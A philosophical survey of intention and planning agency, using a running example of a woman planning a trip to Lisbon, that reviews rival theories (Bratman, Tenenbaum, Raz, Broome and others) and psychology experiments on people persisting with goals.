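If someone asks Marta in April why she is studying a map of Lisbon's trams, she might answer, "I'm visiting my sister in May." Anscombe saw no sharp line between "I am doing A" and "I am going to do A" as answers to such a question. Michael Thompson develops this idea into the view that to intend to do something is to be in progress towards doing it intentionally, however little progress one has made. A man can be crossing the road even if a car hits him as he steps off the kerb. Likewise, Marta can be in progress towards visiting her sister even if she never arrives.

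The view explains why people intend *to do* things and don't simply intend that something be the case. It also explains why "She's packing because she's going to Lisbon" and "She's packing because she intends to go to Lisbon" are nearly interchangeable. And it offers a simple account of coordination, in which buying the ticket, booking the room and packing belong together because they are phases of one action that began when Marta decided.

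But some intentions need no preparation. If Marta decides to blink at three o'clock tomorrow afternoon, she has nothing to do until then, and it is hard to see what is in progress. A defender can reply that the progress may be very slight, but if deciding is enough for progress, saying that her action is under way adds little to saying that she intends to blink.

Mistakes are an even harder problem for the view that intention is action under way. Suppose Marta intends to walk home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turn. If she is no longer on the way to doing so, she intends an action that isn't under way. If she still is, she is on the way to doing something that has become impossible, and the obvious explanation of why her steps count as directed at it is that she intends it. Setiya adds the case of someone who intends to read tonight if there is nothing on the radio. It is hard to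 name an action this person has already begun.

Tenenbaum defends a more cautious view, which he calls minimalism. He accepts that people have intentions for the future, but denies that these impose rational demands beyond those that come from their actions and their judgements about what is good or what they ought to do. As an example of practical incoherence, adapted from Anscombe, he imagines someone who, to refill a house's water supply, adjusts a pipe with one hand while making holes in it with a pickaxe in the other. He sees no clear reason to call two intentions incoherent if they never threaten to lead to anything like this or to conflict with the person's judgements.

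One of Tenenbaum's examples resembles Marta's. Someone judges several holiday destinations equally good, settles on Paris, waits a few days for a pay cheque and then buys a non-refundable ticket. Before he settles on Paris, any demands on him must come from his judgement that a holiday would be good. After he buys the ticket, they can come from what he has done and what he now judges best. If intentions create demands of their own, they must do so in the days between. Tenenbaum argues that nothing in the nature of rational agency forbids him from switching to another city during those days.

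In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), Tenenbaum explains coordination over longer periods by what he calls gappy actions. Brunero's *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence* describes Tenenbaum's example of a person who turns the oven on, checks the cat, whips some eggs, listens to the radio and measures flour. She is baking a cake the whole time, although checking the cat and listening to the radio don't help her bake it. Tenenbaum thinks an intention for the future is an action with a gap at the beginning. Paul explains in *Rational powers and inaction* (2023) that Tenenbaum treats policies the same way. Marta's Sunday calls to her mother would then be parts of one long action with gaps of nearly a week.

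Brunero objects with the case of a swimmer who decides to enter a race tomorrow. She believes she has to register online and that registration is about to close, but she doesn't intend to register. She seems irrational, yet she has done nothing towards swimming in the race and may never do anything. The gaps in baking a cake fall between other steps, but here there are no other steps. Tenenbaum could appeal to her judgement if she thinks she ought to swim. But if she merely picked the race over an equally good way of spending the day, she has no such judgement. He would then have to say that she makes no mistake if she misses the race, while Brunero would say that she must either register or give up her intention.

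Doubts about success also cause difficulties here. According to Paul, Tenenbaum holds that someone who knows no sure way of becoming a millionaire can't pursue that end, only the different end of *trying* to become one. Paul replies that a person who is really trying holds himself to the standard of succeeding. A runner can stay out all night before a marathon and still try to finish it, but if he wants to finish he will go home to bed.

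The accounts therefore give different answers about what keeps Marta to the second weekend between Monday's decision and the flight in May:

| Account | What holds her conduct together | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|
| Value judgement | A remembered conclusion that the trip is desirable | Equal or incomparable options |
| Desire and belief | The pull of her desires, steadied by a belief about what she will do | Equal options before she has spent anything |
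| Belief | Her expectation that she will go, which she can plan around | Aims she doubts she will achieve |
| Action under way | An action that has already begun, with each step as a phase of it | Intentions that need no preparation, and wrong turnings |
| Minimalism | Long actions with gaps in them, and judgements about what is worth doing | A decision she has not yet acted on |
| Planning theory | A state of being settled, which guides her reasoning and resists reopening | Aiming at two results she can't have together |

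## Whether people commit to goals beyond what the goals are worth

Psychologists can test part of the disagreement between the rival accounts. If Marta acts on a running calculation of what each option is worth to her, her plan to visit Lisbon is just the latest result, and she should drop it as soon as another option is worth more. If an intention is a separate state that resists reconsideration, she should sometimes stick to Lisbon even then. Psychologists have looked for this persistence with simple computer games in which they know what each option is worth.

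### Planning as simulation

Reinforcement learning is a theory of how an agent can learn the value of its actions from their outcomes. The agent acts, compares the result with what it expected, and adjusts its expectation. In the model-based version, it also learns how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. It can then simulate a series of actions and estimate their outcome before taking any of them.

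*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, argues that planning simply is this kind of simulation. Its evidence comes from tasks with several stages, in which a person's first choice affects which options she is likely to get next. People's first choices change when those likelihoods or the later rewards change, so they seem to be looking ahead.

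If planning is simulation, two of Bratman's claims are doubtful. He holds that forming an intention ends deliberation, and that the person then considers how to pursue the goal rather than which goal to pursue. But if Marta is considering a weekend in Lisbon, she has to simulate getting there as well as being there. On this view, she chooses the end and the means together, and her planning is itself deliberation. The same applies to small movements, since choosing to have a drink and choosing how to move one's arm towards the glass are part of one simulation.

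Bratman could accept much of this. Marta surely thought about fares before she decided on Lisbon. But she booked her flight home without thinking about how to reach the airport, and two months later she compared the bus with the cab without reconsidering whether to fly. Tasks that begin each round with a fresh choice can't show whether people keep comparing a goal with the alternatives once they are pursuing it.

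Chandra Sripada, who works in philosophy and psychiatry at the University of Michigan, proposed a "valuationist" model of human agency in 2025. According to *Beyond Deliberation*, another abstract for the 2026 conference, people in this model consult representations of value at each decision, and their intentions explain little of what they do. Sripada's slides, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, describe these representations as predictions of the total future reward from an action. In this model, deliberation, planning and self-control all arise from the same machinery.

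A valuationist can accept that people stick with their goals. Sripada suggests that someone who at first enjoys time with his father and displays of athleticism can become attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, and that the team then becomes a source of reward itself. If goals work similarly, pursuing one could make it worth more to the person.

The model needs a way to compare very different things. Sripada's *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* (2026) argues that value provides a single scale for this, against critics who think that some routes to action bypass value. The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv consider the possibility that the brain doesn't represent value in this sense, although the activity of many neurons rises and falls with how much a person values something.

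*Beyond Deliberation* proposes combining valuationism with the planning theory, arguing that valuationism needs something like Bratman's filter of admissibility. A filter based only on value couldn't replace Bratman's, because a person might highly value some options that her plans rule out, as Marta might have valued the free shuttle.

Valuationism could explain how intentions change when nobody is deliberating. The abstract describes someone who decides on a career and finds months later that it no longer motivates her, though she has learned nothing decisive and never reconsidered. Her brain may have replayed past experiences and updated the value it attached to the plan. Her memories may also have lost detail, so that an intention to take one particular job has become an intention to have a certain kind of career. A similar job elsewhere, which she would once have ruled out, then fits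 the intention. She starts deliberating only when such changes are large enough to make it worth the effort. The abstract reports no experiment on this, but its claim about which options an intention rules out is testable.

### Carrying on to the farther restaurant

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, put people in roughly the position of Buridan's ass. Fifty students in China each steered a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants equally far from the starting point. They could earn a bonus for getting there efficiently, and the instructions didn't mention intentions. At every step, the figure had a 10 per cent chance of drifting into a nearby square.

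In the tenth and last round, the program controlled the drift instead of leaving it random. As soon as a player moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed the figure the opposite way. A player who had been eight steps from each restaurant was now nine steps from the one she had chosen and seven from the other. Thirty-five of the 50 players still went to the restaurant they had first headed for. In 50 simulations, an agent that chose its steps to maximise expected reward never did this.

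The simulated agent's score isn't surprising, since the researchers designed it to take the better option. Persisting also added only two steps to the players' route. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, repeated the experiment with 50 new players and found that 56 per cent persisted. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because in the earlier rounds, where the drifts really were random, players ended up at the worse restaurant only 1.8 per cent of the time. They also hadn't put much effort into their choice, since they had taken just one step that favoured it, which the drift had undone.

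Another experiment in the 2023 paper removed even that step. Twenty people played a game like Pac-Man, with two dots always on the screen. When a player ate one dot, a new one appeared somewhere else and the other stayed where it was. If the old and new dots were equally far away, players chose the old one somewhat more often and set off towards it about 50 milliseconds sooner. They seem to have planned to go there next while they were still heading for the first dot. Marta is in a similar position after she has chosen a weekend but before payday.

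However, the preference for the old dot was weak. Players chose the old dot 17 per cent of the time when it was five steps farther away than the new one, and chose the new dot 4 per cent of the time when it was five steps farther away than the old one. Distance mattered much more than any earlier plan. Players had also seen the old dot for longer, which could explain some of the difference without any plan.

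The researchers also built maps with a crossroads, where one path led to a single restaurant and an equally short path left both within reach. An agent that only maximises reward has no reason to prefer either path. People who reached the crossroads after four steps took the path to a single restaurant 86 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 64 per cent in an online replication. But online players who started at the crossroads took it only 34 per cent of the time, apparently preferring to keep their options open until they had decided. When the researchers moved the restaurants slightly so that both paths left both within reach, these preferences disappeared.

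### Filling a fishing net

People lost more by giving up a goal in a game described in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024). (The first author is Eleanor Holton, not the philosopher Richard Holton.) Thirty people filled nets with octopus, crab or fish and earned 25 pence for each full net. On every turn they saw how much of each creature they could add. A net could hold only one kind, so anyone who switched lost everything already in it. The amounts on offer changed gradually from turn to turn and sometimes jumped.

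Suppose a player's net holds 40 creatures and already has 20 fish. The offer of fish then falls to 4 a turn, and the offer of crab rises to 14. If those offers last, she needs five more turns to fill the net with fish but only three to empty it and fill it with crab, so she should switch. To judge such choices, the researchers wrote a program that simulated many possible futures for the offers and chose the creature likely to fill the net soonest.

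This program predicted people's choices better than three simpler rules, which supports the view that people plan by simulating outcomes. But people stuck with their current goal longer than the program would have, and this tendency grew as the net filled. The loss of the catch doesn't explain this, because the program already took it into account. People therefore seem to have looked ahead much as reinforcement learning predicts, while also favouring the goal they had already taken up.

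As the net filled, people became less sensitive to what was on offer, and this affected their response to a good offer of another creature more than their response to a collapse in the supply of the one they were collecting. In a separate session, the researchers briefly flashed pictures of all three creatures before each turn and asked people to click where each had been. People placed the creature they were collecting more accurately than the others, although they knew that this had no effect on their catch. People with a larger difference in accuracy also tended to persist more in the main game, with a correlation of 0.50.

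The researchers also scanned people's brains as they played. Between decisions, the rise in activity with progress towards a full net was strongest in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. People whose activity there tracked progress more closely tended to persist more. In a second study, the researchers gave the game to 23 patients with damage to various parts of the brain. The four with damage to this region persisted less than the other patients and healthy people of the same age. A separate search of the patients' scans identified the same area, which was damaged in five patients. Those five filled their nets faster than the other patients.

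The patients' brain damage made them better at the game, which suggests that the region contributes to persistence and doesn't just reflect it. But this result rests on four or five patients, and the region is also involved in valuing things. *Can we have a second helping?* (2022), a replication of an earlier study of food choices, found that activity there tracked the value people put on foods whether or not they were exercising self-control. A 2026 review, *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, links the region both to selecting goals by comparing their values and to staying engaged with them. A valuationist could therefore say that the damage changed how the patients valued a half-full net.

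The scans also provide evidence on whether people stop evaluating options that conflict with their goal. Signals of the best alternative's value faded as the net filled in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in reward. They did not fade detectably in the anterior cingulate cortex, which became more active when people gave up a goal. If those signals mean what they appear to mean, the brain was still evaluating the alternatives and they had only lost some of their influence, which is a weaker effect than the filter Bratman describes.

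### Effort, habit, attention or intention

The mental effort of changing plans seems unlikely to explain why people carry on to the farther restaurant. A person who maximises value minus that effort might do the same, but working out a new route across an empty grid is easy. Cheng and colleagues also cite a study by Chu and Schulz (2022), in which adults and young children chose between helping a hungry kitten and a lost one. Most kept to their choice even when it later became the more demanding one, though switching took almost no thought. And if players at the crossroads had wanted to save mental effort, those who started there should also have taken the path to a single restaurant.

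Effort alone also doesn't easily explain why people persisted more when others were around. In the 2025 experiments, persistence rose from 56 per cent to 86 per cent when someone sat behind the player reading a book, and to 92 per cent when another person was playing on the same grid. Players with the reader behind them wasted no more steps in the ordinary rounds than people playing alone, so the reader didn't make the game harder. Cheng and colleagues think that people keep to their goals partly to make themselves predictable to others, which recalls Bratman's point about coordination. But the players may just have had an ordinary desire not to look indecisive.

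Habit is a more serious worry for the restaurant experiment. In the first nine rounds, carrying on after a drift was nearly always right, so players had time to learn to do it automatically. The psychologist Robert Zajonc argued in 1965 that an audience strengthens whatever response comes most readily, so a habit might also grow stronger with someone else in the room. A habit of pressing the same button doesn't explain the fishing results as easily, because the creatures changed places on the screen every turn.

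Attention clearly plays a part, but it may be how intentions work rather than an alternative to them. Carruthers points out that attending to one goal suppresses its competitors, so an active intention tends to sustain itself. Research on children fits this. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues tested 50 children aged five and six in *The development of commitment*. They found that only the six-year-olds kept to a future goal when a better one appeared, and that children with better control of their attention were more committed. But some of the children who stuck with their kittens were only four, so the age at which commitment appears may depend on the task.

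To separate intention from these other explanations, an experiment would have to vary only whether people have decided. One group could choose a restaurant at the start, while another headed towards a restaurant knowing they would choose halfway. Both groups would take the same steps and look at the same things. Just before the second group was due to choose, a drift would bring the other restaurant closer, and the screen would show the shortest route to each so that nobody had to work out a new one. The first group should persist more if having decided matters, but the groups should persist equally if effort, habit or attention explains persistence. The researchers would also have to ask the players how much they now valued each restaurant, in case choosing one had made it more attractive.

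A change to the fishing game could test the filter more directly. Players now have to empty their nets to accept a tempting offer of crab. In the new version, they could sometimes put the crab in a second net instead. If the two kinds of offer were worth the same overall and were equally prominent, a person who chose only by value should notice and take them equally often, while a person with a filter should tend to overlook the kind that conflicts with her plan.

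## Whether consistent and coherent plans are rationally required

Experiments can show that people protect their plans, but not that failing to do so would be a mistake. Bratman thinks it usually would be. Suppose that on Friday evening Marta intends both to be in Lisbon the next day and to work her colleague's shift, and knows that she can't do both. She still has time to drop one plan before any harm is done, yet she already seems to have made a mistake. Philosophers disagree about what the mistake is, and some think she has made none, although she is likely to cause herself trouble.

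### The two demands

Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, states the consistency requirement precisely. If a person intends one end and believes that achieving a second would prevent the first, rationality requires her not to intend the second.

Means-end coherence is harder to state precisely. Núñez quotes a version by the philosopher John Broome. Suppose Marta intends to catch the seven o'clock flight. She believes that she will miss it unless she takes the bus, and that she won't take the bus unless she intends to. Under this version, rationality requires her to intend to take the bus.

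Broome includes the belief that she won't take the bus unless she intends to because people don't have to intend everything their ends depend on. In his example, someone has to wake at six to fly to Venice, but he doesn't need to intend to, because his neighbour's donkey brays at six every morning and will wake him anyway. The point also applies to actions. A doctor intends to give a patient enough morphine to relieve her pain, knowing that the dose will kill her. He also intends to admit someone new to a full hospital, which he can do only if he kills a patient. He expects to do that anyway, so he can admit the new patient without intending to kill anyone.

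The requirement to intend the necessary means to one's ends can have a narrow or a wide scope. If the scope is narrow, Marta must intend to take the bus once she intends to catch the flight and believes that catching it depends on her intending to take the bus. If the scope is wide, she must only avoid having that intention and that belief without intending to take the bus. She can do this by deciding to take the bus or by giving up the flight. Write E for her intention to catch the flight, M for her intention to take the bus and O for "rationality requires that", and take her beliefs as given. The narrow form is "if E, then O(M)" and the wide form is "O(if E, then M)". The wide form and E together don't imply O(M).

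### Good habits and single occasions

If intending to do something were a reason to do it, both demands would be easy to explain, but this would allow bootstrapping, as Marta's careless decision to go to Lisbon showed. *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (Raz, 2005) gives a harsher example, in which someone makes it his goal to kill an innocent person. His goal gives him no reason to buy poison, not even a weak one that better reasons outweigh.

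Raz does allow goals to affect people's reasons if the goals are worth having. Running a marathon on August 20th matters a great deal for someone who is trying to run one every day that month, while for anyone else it is just a chance to find out what a marathon feels like. But the runner's goal strengthens her reason to run that day only because it was worth adopting, so a bad goal can't justify itself this way.

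Bratman originally defended the demands for consistency and coherence by appealing to their long-run benefits, without treating intentions as reasons. Setiya compares this defence to a form of utilitarianism that justifies a practice, such as promising, by its good results, even though keeping a particular promise may do more harm than good. The comparison leads to a dilemma.

Suppose Marta's habit of arranging the means to her ends makes her much better off over a year, but this week it prompts her to book a room for a trip she should never have decided to take. If the benefits of the habit give her a reason to act on it each time, then her careless decision has given her a reason to book the room, and this is bootstrapping again. If the benefits support only having the habit, then she has good reason to be the kind of person who does things she has no good reason to do, which Setiya calls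 "rational irrationality".

In 1987 Bratman in effect accepted the second possibility. He tried to make it less strange by distinguishing two perspectives. From the internal perspective, Marta takes her plans as given and looks for a room. From the external perspective, she or someone else can ask whether she should be going at all. The distinction describes well how planners think, but it doesn't remove the problem, because from the external perspective she still has no good reason to book the room.

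### Requirements that are not reasons

Broome answers that rationality can require something of a person without giving her a reason to do it. *Are intentions reasons?* (Broome 2001) treats such requirements as strict, because nothing outweighs them, and relative, because they apply to how a person's states of mind fit together and don't support any of those states individually. The killer who intends to poison someone but won't obtain poison violates such a requirement. He can satisfy it by giving up the murder, which he has every reason to do.

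Beliefs work in a similar way. If Marta believes all the city's museums close on Mondays, she can't coherently deny the tile museum does. It doesn't follow that she ought to believe the tile museum closes on Mondays, since her general belief may be false. If merely believing something gave her a reason to believe whatever followed from it, every belief would support itself, because every statement follows from itself.

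Raz objects that a wide scope doesn't prevent bootstrapping. Suppose the killer has a reason to avoid intending the murder while failing to buy poison. Buying poison is one way to avoid that combination, so it conforms to the reason. Raz concludes that the killer has a reason to buy poison after all. Broome can reply that this would follow if the requirement were a reason, but he denies that it is one. It is then hard to see why anyone should care about satisfying the requirement. According to Daoust, Broome is convinced that such requirements have real authority but can't find a satisfactory argument for it.

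Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational*, also denies that all rational requirements have wide scope. A smoker might believe she has conclusive reason to quit but not intend to. A wide-scope requirement would let her comply by dropping the belief, but her reluctance to quit isn't evidence that she lacks a reason to. Forming the intention seems to be her only reasonable option. Marta, by contrast, can either take the bus or give up the flight, so the wide-scope form suits means-end coherence better than it suits the smoker's case.

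### Coherence and self-governance

Bratman adopted the wide-scope form and then looked for a reason to comply with it that would apply on every occasion. He found that reason in self-governance, which is being guided in thought and action by one's own practical standpoint (roughly, where one stands on what to do). In 2018 he told Stanford News that coherent plans, besides being useful, are "essential to our self-governance".

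Shemmer (2025), in *Synchronic Plan Rationality*, sets out the argument that people have a reason to keep their plans coherent because they have a reason to govern themselves. On this argument, people govern themselves only if the attitudes that guide their actions make up their standpoint, and attitudes can't make up a standpoint unless they cohere with the person's other plans.

On Friday evening, Marta has no standpoint about Saturday. If she sets off for the airport, her intention to go to Lisbon will guide her, but it will be no more *hers* than her intention to go to work. This would be true even if the conflict did no harm. Her reason to resolve it therefore doesn't depend on the long-run benefits of a habit, and Bratman hopes to escape the dilemma this way. That reason doesn't favour Lisbon over work, since giving up either intention would restore her standpoint.

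In his 2009 essay *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, Bratman claims only that there is *normally* a reason, in the particular case, for plans to be consistent and coherent. He also responds to an argument by Setiya about intentions that a person can't change. Suppose the killer can't give up his intention. He can then make his plans coherent only by buying poison, so his reason for coherence seems to become a reason to buy it.

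One reply is that a man who can't give up his intention to murder someone isn't governing himself, and buying poison won't change that, so his reason to govern himself doesn't support buying it. This reply works well if the intention is a compulsion, but less well if he can't give it up because he cares most about revenge, since what a person cares about most seems to be a central part of his standpoint.

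The argument may also imply that ordinary mixed feelings are irrational. On Sunday, Marta may be glad to be going home and sorry to leave her sister. If self-governance requires an undivided standpoint, she seems to have a reason to get rid of one of these feelings. But mixed feelings at the end of a holiday are not irrational, although the philosopher Harry Frankfurt regarded ambivalence as a kind of disease of the will. Bratman's best response is probably to limit the argument to intentions. Marta can feel both ways and still have settled on catching the plane, but if she intended to be in two places at once, she would not have settled on either.

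Shemmer's own objection is that self-governance can't supply a reason for coherence on *every* occasion. Trivial cases make this plausible. Suppose that at the airport Marta still vaguely intends to buy her mother a tile, knows she must go to the shop now to get one, and stays in her seat without giving up the intention. Her plans are incoherent, but it is hard to believe that this makes her govern her life, or even that weekend, any less. Bratman makes exceptions for trivial and tragic cases, so he might agree about the tile. But if self-governance gives Marta no reason for coherence there, it may also give none in some cases that matter more.

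Shemmer thinks people do have general reasons to keep their plans coherent, and that these are enough to show that planning is central to deliberation. That would save much of Bratman's theory, but it wouldn't answer the dilemma. The pragmatic defence already provided general reasons, but it didn't provide a reason for Marta to be coherent this week.

### Deriving the demands from belief

Cognitivists try to explain the demands without appealing to self-governance. Brunero's *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality* describes cognitivism in this sense as the view that requirements on beliefs can explain some of the requirements on intentions. If intending involves believing, Marta's conflicting intentions for Saturday involve conflicting beliefs, which would explain the demand for consistency.

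The argument for means-end coherence takes a few more steps. Marta intends to catch her flight, so she believes that she will. She also believes that she will catch it only if she takes the bus. It follows from these beliefs that she will take the bus. If she doesn't intend to take it, and so has no belief that she will, she fails to draw an obvious conclusion that bears on what to do next.

Bratman objects that a person can correct this failure without forming an intention. Suppose Marta falsely remembers deciding at breakfast to take the bus. She now believes she will take it, and her beliefs fit together with no gaps. But her plan still lacks a means, because she does not intend to take the bus. At half past four, nothing will prompt her to leave the café.

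The philosopher R. Jay Wallace starts from a weaker assumption, that people intend only what they believe to be possible. As Raz reports the argument, a person who intends an end but not the means believes that achieving the end is possible, that it is possible only if she intends the means, and that she doesn't intend the means. Wallace holds that these beliefs are incoherent.

Raz is willing to grant this, but doubts that it identifies what is wrong. People who falsely believe that they can do something may waste a lot of effort trying. The person in Wallace's example won't, because she isn't taking any steps towards her end. Her failure to act, which was supposed to be the problem, protects her from the consequences of her false belief, so something else must be wrong with her.

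### Whether ordinary reasons are enough

Raz, Kolodny and Tenenbaum doubt that any special norms require plans to be consistent and coherent. These "myth theorists", as Bratman calls them, think that when a person's plans don't fit together, she is usually failing to respond to ordinary reasons for acting or believing.

Russell (2021), in *The Myth of a State of Intending*, explains the view with several cases. In one, Anna intends to be in Vancouver by midnight and believes she has to take the next flight, but she doesn't intend to take it. If she has decisive reason to be in Vancouver by midnight, and is right about the flight, she also has decisive reason to take it. Her mistake is that she ignores that reason, and we can explain this without adding a rule against intending ends without means.

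In another of Russell's cases, which resembles Marta's Friday evening, Bill intends to meet Carla on the west side of town and Dan on the east side, but believes that meeting Dan would prevent him from meeting Carla. If he has more reason to meet Carla, his intention to meet Dan interferes with what he should do. If he has equal reason to meet each, the two intentions interfere with each other, and he has decisive reason to give one up.

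These explanations have the considerable advantage of using only reasons that everyone already accepts. They are less convincing when the end is worthless. If Anna has no good reason to be in Vancouver, she has no decisive reason to take the flight. Yet something is still wrong with her planning if she insists that she is going to Vancouver but shows no interest in any way of getting there.

Kolodny argues that the pressure people feel to be coherent comes from the reasons they *think* they have. If Anna thinks she has conclusive reason to go to Vancouver, she will also think she has conclusive reason to take the flight, even if she is mistaken about both. To her, the rational requirement is therefore indistinguishable from a reason. This explains the pressure people feel when they believe a foolish end is worth pursuing, but it doesn't obviously cover someone who adopts an end against her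 own judgement and then neglects the means, because she doesn't think she has good reason to pursue the end.

Raz explains such cases as a failure to function properly. He imagines a woman who says she has resolved to buy a car and agrees that she can't buy it without making an offer, but says she never intends to make one. She may be better off without the car, but her ability to act effectively has broken down, as it has in anyone who can't stop dithering. Wallace (2005), in *Comment on Raz*, describes the capacities Raz has in mind as virtues of agency, which generally help people achieve what they set out to do.

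According to Raz, these failures are not peculiar to means and ends. A teacher may believe that he ought to care about his teaching but not care. Another may care and know that good teaching requires detailed comments on essays, but still fail to write any. Only the second teacher neglects the means to an end he has, but the same weakness of will can explain both failures. Raz therefore calls the idea of a separate, "instrumental" kind of rationality a myth.

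Raz's account resembles Bratman's more than the word "myth" suggests. Both start from what a well-functioning agent is like, and both deny that bad ends create reasons to pursue them. They disagree about whether the woman who won't make an offer has any reason to make her plans coherent, apart from her reasons for and against buying the car. Raz says she has none, just as he thinks people have no reason to give up beliefs merely because they contradict each other. A contradiction shows that at least one belief is false, but not which one, and people already know that some of their beliefs are false. This seems right about beliefs formed over a lifetime, but less plausible about Marta's two intentions for Saturday, since she knows which ones clash and will have to act on one of them tomorrow.

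### Two guns and two targets

Bratman's video game is a problem for the demand for consistency itself. A player wins by hitting either of two targets. She has a gun in each hand and can aim at both targets as easily as at one. The game ends as soon as she hits one target, so she knows she can't hit both. Suppose each shot has a 40 per cent chance of hitting. She should clearly fire both guns, because she then loses only when both shots miss, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the time, so she wins 64 per cent of the time instead of 40.

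If she hits the first target, she hits it intentionally, because she was aiming at it and used her skill to hit it. People seem to intend whatever they do intentionally, an assumption Bratman calls the "Simple View", so she presumably intended to hit it. But she was aiming at the second target in the same way, so she must have intended to hit that one too. She then had two intentions that she knew she couldn't carry out together, yet she was perfectly rational.

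At least one part of this reasoning must be wrong. Bratman keeps the demand for consistency and gives up the Simple View. On his account, the player, like Marta in the two competitions, intends only to *try* to hit each target. McCann's objection about extra states of mind applies here too. Bratman's answer also makes the ordinary phrase "with the intention of" ambiguous, because the player fires her left gun with the intention of hitting the first target but, on his account, doesn't intend to hit it.

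Critics who agree with McCann can keep the Simple View and treat consistency as a demand that other considerations sometimes outweigh. On this view, people should generally avoid intending two things they can't both do, but not when intending both is the best way to achieve one of them. Richard Holton has suggested instead that the player partially intends to hit each target, as someone can partially believe it will rain.

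Bratman distinguishes intending from aiming at a target because an intention, in his sense, normally supports further planning and aiming doesn't. Marta can arrange lunch on the assumption that she will be in Lisbon, but the player can't sensibly arrange anything on the assumption that she will hit the first target. McCann could accept that difference and still ask why we need two states of mind to explain it, when the player's doubts about her marksmanship already do.

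Núñez proposes changing the norm instead. He points out that in response to the braying donkey example, philosophers kept means-end coherence but limited it to means that a person believes she has to *intend*. He changes the consistency norm in a similar way. Under his version, if a person intends one end and believes that *intending* a second would prevent the first, rationality requires her not to intend the second.

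The player satisfies this norm. Hitting the second target would prevent her from hitting the first, but intending to hit it might not, because she may well miss. If the second target were so close that she couldn't miss it, intending to hit it would prevent her from hitting the first, and intending both would be irrational. Marta's intentions for Saturday also break the norm, because if she intends to work the shift, she can expect to be at work and not in Lisbon.

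The revised norm also helps with a problem about long lists of plans, which Sam Shpall calls the calendar paradox. Suppose Marta has forty intentions for the month and a 98 per cent chance of carrying out each, whatever happens to the others. Her chance of carrying out all forty is only about 45 per cent. If a long record of forgotten errands convinces her that she will fail at one or two, she can't both carry out all forty and be right about that. Yet it would be silly to cancel anything. No single intention would prevent her from carrying out another, so Núñez's norm doesn't require her to change her plans.

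Myth theorists can explain the video game without any norm of consistency. If the two shots are equally likely to land first, firing both guns lowers the player's chance of hitting the first target from 40 to 32 per cent, because the other shot sometimes ends the game. She accepts this because she only wants to win, and firing both raises her chance of winning. Bill's two intentions interfere with each other and gain him nothing. The player therefore has ordinary reasons to keep both her aims, and Bill has ordinary reasons to drop one of his.

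Núñez observes that nobody has produced a case in which a person has most reason to violate his norm, though he doesn't claim that the norm is a genuine requirement. Even a myth theorist could therefore accept that rational people never violate it. The dispute would then be about why they don't. For the myth theorist, someone who intends an end and also intends something that she expects to prevent it is wasting her effort. Bratman would add that she has not yet taken a stand on what to do, and that this would be a fault even if the wasted effort did her no harm.

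## Whether plans make one agent out of a series of moments

So far this report has discussed self-governance at single moments, such as the Friday evening when Marta intended to be in two places the next day. But people also speak of running their own lives, which they do over time. The Marta who lived by desire might have known where she stood on Monday, when she bought the ticket, and again on Friday, when she agreed to the shift. Bratman thinks she would still have lacked something that plans can supply.

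### What plans add to being the same person

She is one person all week. She has one body, and on Friday she remembers Monday's phone call. The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) held that being conscious of one's past in this way makes someone the same person over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains that, for Locke, a person today is the same as a past person if her consciousness "can be extended backwards" to that earlier person. Readers usually take this to mean that she remembers the earlier person's thoughts and experiences. Later philosophers in Locke's tradition also count other psychological ties, including the tie between forming an intention and carrying it out.

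Plans create many ties of this kind. When Marta books her flight in March, she is planning for a Sunday in May and will fill in the details later. When that Sunday comes, she looks for a bus because she booked the flight. In between, her intention persists without her having to form it again, and it guides what she thinks about. A longing for Lisbon on Monday and a wish to oblige a colleague on Friday have no such connection to each other.

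Bratman's earlier work also used these "Lockean ties" to explain which of a person's attitudes represent where she stands. Suppose Marta has a policy of giving no weight to anger when she answers her boss. The policy connects her conduct over many years, so on this account she is the one deciding when she follows it and ignores a flash of anger. In *What good is a diachronic will?*, Ferrero (2008) objects that plans for single occasions also help connect a person's life over time, so policies should have no special status.

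The claim is that if Marta stopped planning, her life would have less unity and she would govern less of it, not that she would stop being one person.

### Ulysses at the mast

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, starts from the requirement that a person who governs herself over a period must govern herself at the relevant times within it. By this standard, Ulysses managed himself successfully over time but did not govern himself over time. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had himself tied to the mast of his ship. He survived as planned, but while the Sirens sang, the ropes determined what he did, and his own view of what to do had no effect.

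Governing oneself at each moment isn't enough either, because someone could do that and still drop every project the day after starting it. Bratman therefore also requires the ties typical of planned activity. The person's plans settle questions about what to do, refer to her earlier and later plans, and fit together as she fills in their details.

These ties can hold at one level of a plan and break at another. Bratman imagines a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law but still intends to get her degree. If she has learned something that gives her conclusive reason to switch, carrying on with criminal law would be stubborn. If she could have governed herself just as well by carrying on, the switch makes her somewhat less self-governing over time, although she keeps her larger plan. Bratman takes the same view of people who switch back and forth between options they can't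 rank.

Bratman earlier explained why these ties, rather than others, matter to self-governance by appealing to what plans are for. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker had described psychological continuity as the "playing out over time" of what a person's mental states characteristically do. Intentions characteristically settle questions in ways that connect earlier and later conduct, so a planner who governs herself over time should have intentions that do this. Bratman now thinks this argument is inconclusive, because a critic can reply that intentions are meant to connect a person's conduct only for as long as she thinks the reasons strongly favour her plan. Bratman therefore looks for support in how different people act together.

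### Acting together with oneself

Two sisters who cook dinner together are doing something different from two strangers who happen to be cooking in the same hostel kitchen, even if the strangers are careful not to collide. Bratman explains the difference by how the sisters' intentions and beliefs are connected, without supposing that they share a group mind. He thinks the conditions he lists are enough for a robust case of acting together, though weaker forms may not need all of them.

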